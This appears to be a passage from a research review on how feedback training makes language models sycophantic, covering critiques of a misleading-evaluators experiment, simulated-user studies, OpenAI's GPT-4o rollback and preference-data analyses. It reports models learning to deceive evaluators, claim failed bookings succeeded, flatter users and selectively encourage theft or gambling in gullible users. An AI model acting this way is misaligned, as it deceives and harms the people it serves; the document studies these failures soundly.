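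Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited, since they corrected only one of three settings, and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, which they call clearly true in theory and already seen in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the original experiment is much evidence of how far this incentive takes effect in ordinary training with paid raters, and they think its effect sizes are probably much too large.

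### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the experiment was meant to study how flawed supervision affects a model. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and they say shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories.

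The point that nobody asked the model to deceive is fair, because any reward that people or programs supply has flaws, and training on a flawed reward is not the same as training a model to lie. The defence of withholding the passage from the reward model is weaker. By the paper's account, the task-specific ratings came from people without a time limit, and judges in the earlier debate experiment had other help, such as verified quotations. A reward model without the passage also has much less to judge by than a person who has three minutes with it.

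Shortening the passage for the model in training is even harder to defend as a simulation of weak supervision, because it limits what the model knows rather than what the evaluator sees. A model that cannot find the right answer has little to gain from honesty under any evaluator, so the experiment mixes the effects of the model's ignorance with those of the evaluator's limited view, which the theory treats separately.

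### What survives

The human results still hold. Training against a reward model that could not check the facts made people more likely to accept wrong answers, including people who had the passage in front of them and were paid to be accurate. This is evidence that persuasion learned from such a reward model can carry over to human judges, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. The 24-point rise is also not a sound estimate of the effect's size in a commercial assistant.

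The programming result is more credible because its faults are less serious and its reward resembles how the judges checked programs. But a program computed the reward, there were few judges, and nobody has rerun the experiment with the faults corrected.

Neither task involved sycophancy, because no user stated an opinion for the model to agree with. The results are relevant to the general claim that training favours output that looks right to an evaluator who cannot check it, but they don't show whether agreeing with a user makes output look right.

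### A clean test of observability

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of what the judge can see. Its judge was a language model, and a second system revised its answers in response to the judge's feedback. When the judge could not see the source that the answers had to agree with, the revised answers were worse than the originals on two of three collections of texts, and on the third the loss was within noise. The judge did nearly as well with about a tenth of the source as with all of it, provided that tenth was the part nearest the claims. Wen and colleagues' model also received about a tenth of each passage, but always the opening. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* revised answers instead of training a model, and it used no human judges.

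A decisive experiment would train copies of the same model on judges who differ only in what they can see. The passages should be short enough that judges have time to read them in full. Researchers would recruit judges from one pool, give them the same pay, instructions and pairs of answers, and show the passages to a randomly chosen half. Each group's choices would train a separate reward model. Both reward models and the assistant should receive the whole passage, as in Lang and colleagues' theory, which limits the evaluator's view but not the learning algorithm's. The two training runs would then differ only in the human choices.

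Once both copies have been trained with the same optimization pressure, new judges of both kinds would rate answers from each copy and from the base policy. The theory predicts that the copy trained on judges without the passage will be right less often than the other copy but look better to such judges. Comparing that copy with the base policy would give the change in E⁺ directly. Detecting a 9-point rise from 24% would take roughly 400 independent verdicts per policy. Ratings from judges with the passage would show whether the persuasion also works on people who can check.

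Repeating the training at several values of β would test the size of the effect as well as its direction. Before each run, researchers could sample the base policy's answers, measure their rewards, and use the formula for penalized training to predict how many wrong answers the judges would accept after training.

To extend the experiment to sycophancy, researchers could add a user's mistaken opinion about the passage to half of the prompts in each arm. If deference to that opinion rose only in the copy whose judges lacked the passage, this would suggest that the judges mistakenly believed the opinion was correct. An equal rise in both copies would suggest that the judges preferred answers that agreed with the user.

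## Training on users' own ratings

The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment were paid outsiders with no personal stake in the answers. Companies can also train on ratings from the users who asked the questions, usually collected with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are free and plentiful, but users often hope for a particular answer, and the assistant may know something about the person who will rate its answer.

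### Four kinds of simulated user

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for them in four environments.

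| Environment | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the urge and leave out the risks |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
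| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To nudge the user into trying it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Each of the earlier explanations has a counterpart here. The booking assistant's user sees only what the assistant reports, as with the assistant that hides installation errors. In the therapy and politics environments, users like being agreed with. The advice environment shows how hindsight feedback can fail. Its users rate part of the conversation after they have acted, but the good experience comes before the last rating and the harm would come after it.

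The training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so needs no paired comparisons. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations with the simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations were marked good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad. KTO then made replies like those in the good conversations more likely and replies like those in the bad ones less likely, and the next round started from the resulting model.

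Before training, the model behaved well in almost all situations except some involving advice, although it already agreed a good deal with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked the model to approve a plan to sell medication stolen from the pharmacy and buy lottery tickets with the money. The trained model called the plan clever and the theft a kind of temporary loan. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

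Earlier examples suggested that a low base rate limits what training can do. Repeated rounds weaken that limit because each round multiplies the odds again. If every round tripled the odds of a behaviour that began at 0.1%, ten rounds would raise it to 98%. The behaviour must still appear in the sampled conversations before it can be rewarded. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO overcame this by learning from small changes in harmless replies that slightly raised the rating.

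The experiment was meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often real users would train an assistant to behave this way. The researchers prompted the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, and the booking tool always failed. They also concede that rewarding harmful actions with better ratings later in the conversation is unrealistic. When ratings favour harm this strongly, the formula for penalized training already predicts that harm will become the norm under enough optimization pressure. The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can produce this outcome from a well-behaved model.

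### When only a few users are susceptible

Users in a therapy-like conversation are unlikely to all reward encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded good advice, and only some rewarded encouragement. The assistant could read background notes on each user, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot.

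Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were smaller.

One could object that the notes gave the answer away, since "gullible" is close in meaning to "easily exploited". Four control experiments, each with equal numbers of both kinds of user, changed what the assistant could see:

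- Without the notes, but with openings that still made the difference fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With openings that barely differed, it struggled to tell users apart from a single message but had no trouble after two turns.
- With identical openings, it could go only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.
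- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to encourage users who liked red and to advise those who liked blue. It learned this faster than in the original version.

The colour experiment is the most informative because it shows that the assistant can learn to target vulnerable users from a cue that correlates with their ratings, without understanding what makes them vulnerable. Williams and colleagues suspect that a note describing a user as gullible slowed learning because it made the safety-trained model more cautious at first.

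### Why the models predict this

The formula for penalized training gives the probability of an answer separately for each prompt x, which includes whatever the assistant knows about the user. The assistant's answers to users who like red therefore depend on how those users rate answers, not on their share of the population.

Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 2 points above good advice, and everyone else rates it 2 points below. The base policy encourages harm 1% of the time, 2% of users are susceptible, and β = 3. The table shows how often the assistant encourages harm.

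| | Susceptible users | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After, if it can tell them apart | 80% | under 0.01% | 1.6% |
| After, if it cannot | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If the assistant can't tell users apart, it has to choose answers by their average reward, so a majority who rate accurately protect the minority who don't. That protection disappears once the assistant can tell them apart. Any theory in which training maximizes the observed return in each context predicts this, whether the ratings are wrong because an error is hidden from users, their expectations are inflated or they like being agreed with. The 2% result therefore supports what these theories have in common but can't be used to tell which is right.

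The formula assumes unlimited data, but in practice a group has to be large enough to learn from. The selection rule may have helped by giving susceptible users a larger share of the positive examples. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as positive, and according to the paper's pseudocode, the researchers ranked all conversations together. If susceptible users gave the highest ratings, that 2% could have supplied up to a third of the positive examples. A real thumbs-up button would have a similar effect if the people who are easiest to please also press it most.

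Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the assistant usually knows nothing about them and can learn only what works on average. Shapira and colleagues base their conjecture on a different reason to expect trouble from users' own ratings, which is that people who write a prompt are more likely to share its misconception. Chatbot Arena votes also come from prompt writers, so both reasons could apply there.

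The last column of the table also shows that targeted behaviour is hard to detect, because a test that averages over users would find a rise from 1% to 1.6%. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks by Sharma and colleagues (2023). One adds a user's opinion to quiz questions, and the other asks for feedback on work that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

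Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because scores often barely changed even for models whose users had all been susceptible. A model that learned to encourage gamblers did not also learn to defer on quiz questions. Some habits did spread to new situations, as when the model trained to give harmful advice also lied about bookings, which its training had not included. The reward seems to have taught these models to please users in particular kinds of situation, and a forecast of a general increase in sycophancy would have been wrong.

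The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement as for the user's own good, sometimes while planning to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. Some of the safeguards they tried helped in some environments, and some replaced an obvious fault with a subtler one.

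### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a user who told the assistant he was going to stop taking his medication and got a reply that began "I am so proud of you". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

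OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), is much more specific. It explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

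OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. These are two separate effects, and some invented numbers show how they combine. Suppose the primary signal has a reward tilt of −1, so it favours correction, and the thumbs signal has a tilt of 1.5 toward agreement. If the thumbs signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the combined tilt is

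0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 1.5 = −0.5.

The combined reward still favours correction, but with a base agreement rate of 30% and β = 3, adding the thumbs signal raises agreement after training from 2.1% to 8.7%. A thumbs signal with no tilt would have raised it to 3.7% by diluting the primary signal. An update can therefore make an assistant several times more sycophantic without the overall reward favouring agreement, so it would be a mistake to look only for a positive tilt.

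### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting these measurements over its testers.

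The theory predicts that the A/B test would go well. Such tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. The first two are estimates of how good the answers look to users, and the update had trained the model on one of them.

If users rewarded agreeable answers, it is harder to explain why so many objected publicly within days. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but tire of it with repetition. That would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback and Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one. Or the people who complained may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up. OpenAI published nothing that would settle this.

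The behaviours OpenAI reported give a small clue about their cause. Besides flattery, OpenAI lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. A reward for raising people's expectations should lead an assistant to cheer up a pessimist, so reinforcing a user's doubts looks more like the result of a reward for agreement or emotional validation. However, the list is the company's own summary of what it saw, and nobody has published counts of each behaviour.

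### What the episode can support

OpenAI released no reward weights, no A/B test results and no measurement of how much more often the model agreed with users. It also did not report training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, so its account of the cause is an inference. The company called it an "early assessment" and hedged it with "likely" and "may have". Several things changed at once, and memory is a plausible contributor because it gives the assistant information about the user. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Williams and colleagues' models treated susceptible users differently, but OpenAI did not report this behaviour in its model.

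It is also unclear how new the signal was. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as an established part of training, while in its second it said the update introduced an additional reward based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before. The earlier version may also be a poor baseline for comparison. Fortune quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which implies that the problem began before April 24.

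The episode is still useful evidence about the direction of the effect, because a widely used assistant became noticeably more sycophantic after OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward, as the theory predicts if those ratings favour agreement. It doesn't test the size of the effect, because any increase would have fitted the theory. For such a test, OpenAI would have to publish the agreement rate before training, the average reward under each signal for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them, and the agreement rate after training with the thumbs signal on and off.

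### Figures from later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The latter resembles hindsight feedback and would have the same weakness when users never discover that the advice was bad.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) contains the first figures. OpenAI had scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could elicit a bad response, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

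Testing the formal models requires this kind of number, but this one isn't enough. If sycophantic answers were already uncommon, a fall of 69% divides their odds by about 3.2, which corresponds to a change of about −1.2 in β times the tilt. Many combinations of pressure and reward would produce that change. GPT-5 was also a new model with its own base rate, so the new reward may not account for the whole fall. The comparison is with a later GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

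A low score may also partly reflect sycophancy that the scoring misses. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* objects that training against visible sycophancy will eventually produce sycophancy that people don't notice, though it grants that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now. The earlier calculation with an imperfect agreement detector somewhat supports this worry, since under strong pressure most of the remaining agreement was the kind the detector missed. The drop in real traffic is only reassuring if OpenAI's measurement of that traffic catches forms of sycophancy that the training score misses, and the system card does not explain how either one works.

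OpenAI's later publications do not continue the series. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduces a test for emotional reliance on the assistant and reports 65–80% fewer inadequate answers in sensitive conversations, such as those with users in distress. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, includes tests on mental health and emotional reliance but no separate test for sycophancy. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

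Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked its assistant Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier assessed whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After working on its training data for guidance, Anthropic found that the rate in relationship guidance was half as high with Claude Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6, and that other areas improved too. Because the classifier combines capitulation, praise and frankness in one verdict, it is unclear which of them changed.

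## What human preference data reward

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures measure how assistants behave. To predict that behaviour, the formal models need an estimate of how much evaluators prefer agreement when the user is wrong. Researchers can estimate this preference from public collections of human comparisons, but the earliest attempt did not record whether the user was right.

### Early estimates from Anthropic

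Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or a better match for the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The team then estimated a weight α for each feature in

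P(first over second) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley–Terry rule with a weighted sum of features as the reward. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. Under the formula for penalized training, that difference would raise agreement from 30% to 35% at β = 1 and to 59% at β = 5.

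That figure is probably too high for false claims. The crowdworkers rewarded truthfulness as well as matching the user, so an answer that endorses a false claim gains on matching but loses on truthfulness. In this regression, the tilt is the weight on matching minus the weight on truthfulness, which could be positive or negative. The matching feature also covers harmless cases, such as giving a vegetarian a recipe without meat.

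Sharma and colleagues therefore tested false claims directly, using 266 misconceptions. They ranked a misconception as harder if Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, gave it a higher probability of being true. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction lost mostly because it lacked an explanation. A correction that explained the error usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

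Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Because these raters had not written the prompts, the trend suggests that some were persuaded by claims they could not check, though it does not rule out that raters also preferred agreement. The rates are also a poor estimate of the average tilt, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the theory averages over the answers a base policy usually gives.

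### One reward model, different effects

Sharma and colleagues then measured how optimization affected three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means judging a text more favourably when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means shifting a factual answer toward the user's suggestion, and mimicry means repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry as N rose to 32. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In an assistant trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, with no clear trend in mimicry.

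The same reward model was thus associated with less mimicry under one method and more under the other. The covariance identity is consistent with this because the two methods started from different models and weight high rewards differently. A reward model's tilt depends on the base policy, so a tilt measured on one model's answers may have the wrong sign for another's.

Another test shows how much a better reward signal could have helped. The team told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and kept the highest-scoring one. About 75% of the answers selected using the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% using an ideal judge that always favoured the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

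### A grader that checks the claim first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta also applied the grader described earlier to preference data. The grader is a language model that checks each of the user's claims before classifying the reply. It labels personal experiences such as "My boss yelled at me today" unverifiable and accepts them unless they show signs of distorted thinking, such as delusions of grandeur. If a message contains several claims, the grader classifies the reply by its most serious failure.

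The grader flags inappropriate agreement and also gives each answer an agreeability score from 0 to 6. The score measures how far the answer sides with the user, whether or not siding with them is appropriate.

Three authors labelled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. The grader therefore overstates how common inappropriate agreement is, but this matters less when comparing two answers to the same prompt. It also matched expert verdicts on 92 of 99 further examples.

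Comparing two answers is also harder than judging one. When two other language models regraded the preference data, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the answers tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors shrink the measured difference between preferred and rejected answers, so people's real preferences may be somewhat stronger than the study measured.

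### Three datasets compared

The study covers 41,783 graded instances, each containing at least one user claim. They come from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people in five countries chose among four answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split these four-way choices into pairs. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

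| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Tied | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset, but they don't explain why Community Alignment has the smallest margin. Without ties, the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment. All three graders found positive margins in all three datasets.

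*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similarly partial preference in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins fell to +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. People objected more clearly to the opposite mistake, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When exactly one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair made this mistake, it won 26% of the time. A reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones could learn from such choices to penalize challenges to users in general.

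### When the user is wrong

The next table gives the agreeability margin for some kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
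| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is concentrated in cases where agreement is often appropriate, which weakens the idea that human feedback simply teaches flattery. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena. The largest margin in the table is in Chatbot Arena, on moral claims that the grader judged invalid.

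That margin may be imprecise, since the paper reports any category with more than 100 pairs and this one may be small. With 100 pairs, half of them tied, chance could move the margin by about 13 points in either direction. Even so, these data offer little support for the claim that Chatbot Arena's voters reward agreement only when it is deserved.

Voters seem to respond to what the user asked for. When users made an invalid claim and invited criticism, the Chatbot Arena margin was −3.5%, so voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. When users made a valid claim and plainly wanted validation, the margin was +21.8%. A fixed bonus for agreement, as in the earlier example of a rater who likes being agreed with, would not produce this pattern. The bonus would have to depend on whether the user wanted an honest opinion.

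### What the annotators were doing

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their annotators had different tasks. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Chatbot Arena's voters may simply pick the answer they like. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which may have led its annotators to judge more reflectively.

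The instructions in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* complicate this explanation. The Community Alignment dataset shows almost no taste for agreement, although its instructions could be expected to encourage one. They told annotators to go by their own opinion instead of an external rubric, and guided them to talk to the model about something related to their values. If the instructions are the cause, the important part may be the invitation to think about values, or that annotators were paid for considered judgments.

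Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment's annotators rated answers in their own conversations, as Chatbot Arena's voters do, so the result shows that rating one's own conversations is not enough to create a strong preference for agreement. It could still strengthen such a preference, but this can't be tested with either dataset because neither includes outsiders' ratings of the same answers.

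Several other differences could account for the gap. Chatbot Arena has more users who seem closed to criticism, Community Alignment has more claims about morals and about the users themselves, and the two datasets gave people different answers to choose from. Language probably doesn't explain the gap, because the margin in the English part of Community Alignment is only +0.7%. A direct test would randomly assign people to groups with different instructions and show every group the same pairs of answers, so that only the instructions could make the tilt differ.

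### From margins to reward tilt

The theory requires the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, averaged over such pairs for each prompt. A win–loss margin does not determine this quantity. With a margin of 2 points, inappropriate agreement could win 11% of pairs and lose 9%, or win 3% and lose 1%. Excluding ties, its chance of winning is 55% in the first case and 75% in the second.

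A tie here means that the grader gave both answers the same verdict, not that the annotator was indifferent, so the choice between them gives no evidence about agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report the wins and losses as well as the margins, which makes a rough conversion possible. The table uses only pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately. It treats the log-odds of that answer winning as the tilt and applies the formula for penalized training to a base agreement rate of 30%.

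| Dataset | Inappropriate agreement wins | Log-odds | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 37% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 35% | 56% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 0.02 | 30% | 32% |

Two of these three preferences would matter a lot under strong optimization, though all three look weak. The calculation is only illustrative. The answers came from many different models, and the answer that agreed inappropriately may have been preferred because it was clearer or more detailed.

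Pooling prompts also hides how much they vary. Suppose agreement wins 90% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. Its pooled win rate is 55%, which at β = 1 predicts a rise in agreement from 30% to 34%. Applying the formula to each half separately gives rates of 79% and 10%, an average of 45%. A pooled preference near zero is therefore compatible with the finding by Shapira and colleagues that reward models favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts.

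Preference data can increase sycophancy even without containing any examples of it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined the comparisons used to train OLMo 3, an open model. Other language models wrote the answers. A user corrected the model on a fact in only 11 comparisons, and none of the preferred answers gave in wrongly. Yet after DPO on these data, the model abandoned 32% of its correct answers when users objected, up from 12%.

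The likely cause is that the models that wrote the preferred answers were more prone to capitulate than those that wrote the rejected ones. DPO seems to have passed this difference on through answers about unrelated matters. Chatbot Arena also usually pairs answers from different models, so the same could happen with human choices if people favour models that happen to be more sycophantic. Counting agreeing answers in the data, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, would not detect this effect.

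### Rubrics that reward support

Many assistants now learn partly from AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether a judge's instructions can introduce sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric that emphasized it. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A paired rubric for each value emphasized its opposite.

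The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rubric, then tested the copies on more than 3,000 messages that invite inappropriate agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference, 2.95 points overall, was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

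A neutral rubric gave 37.9%, so emphasizing the values added about 2 points and suppressing them removed about 1. The gap between the paired rubrics had been only 1.66 points halfway through training and was still growing, as the theory predicts when optimization pressure increases. The team chose values likely to cause trouble, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary rubrics. Among 20 values picked at random, emphasizing some raised inappropriate agreement and emphasizing others lowered it.

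### A profile placed before the question

In the last of their three studies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the information about the user that they gave to 14 finished models. The users were invented, and each message was designed to exploit some trait of its supposed author, such as professional expertise or political identity. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference.

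The profile made every model more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. But Opus agreed inappropriately only about 0.2% of the time without the profile, and the profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by about two and a half in both models. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think real profiles would usually have less influence, because their invented users express themselves more clearly and consistently than real people do.

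The same trained model answered with and without the profile, so a difference in training feedback can't explain the change. Training may have led these models to adapt to whatever information they have about a user, as it led Williams and colleagues' models to single out susceptible people. But a theory based on evaluators' choices can predict the effect of a profile only if it also includes how those choices varied with the information the model had about the user.

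## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

If evaluators' choices make assistants sycophantic, sycophancy should appear or grow when a model starts training on those choices. Outsiders can check this for a few open models because the developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training.

Early results conflicted. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models short biographies in which a user stated a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked which of two answers the model supported. Large models already sided with the user after pretraining, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) put the language-research questions to OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy at any size. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users, as the training explanation predicts. *Locating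 Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the wider disagreement to measurement, because researchers have used "sycophancy" for behaviours that may arise at different stages.

### Three tests at every checkpoint

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on every checkpoint of three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question after a rebuttal that proposes a wrong one. The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' biographies, and a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as emotional validation and indirect advice. The preference training stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3.

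| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
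| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine is 0.3 points. Every SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. The largest increases came earlier, between the base model and SFT, when social sycophancy scores rose by 27 to 35 points.

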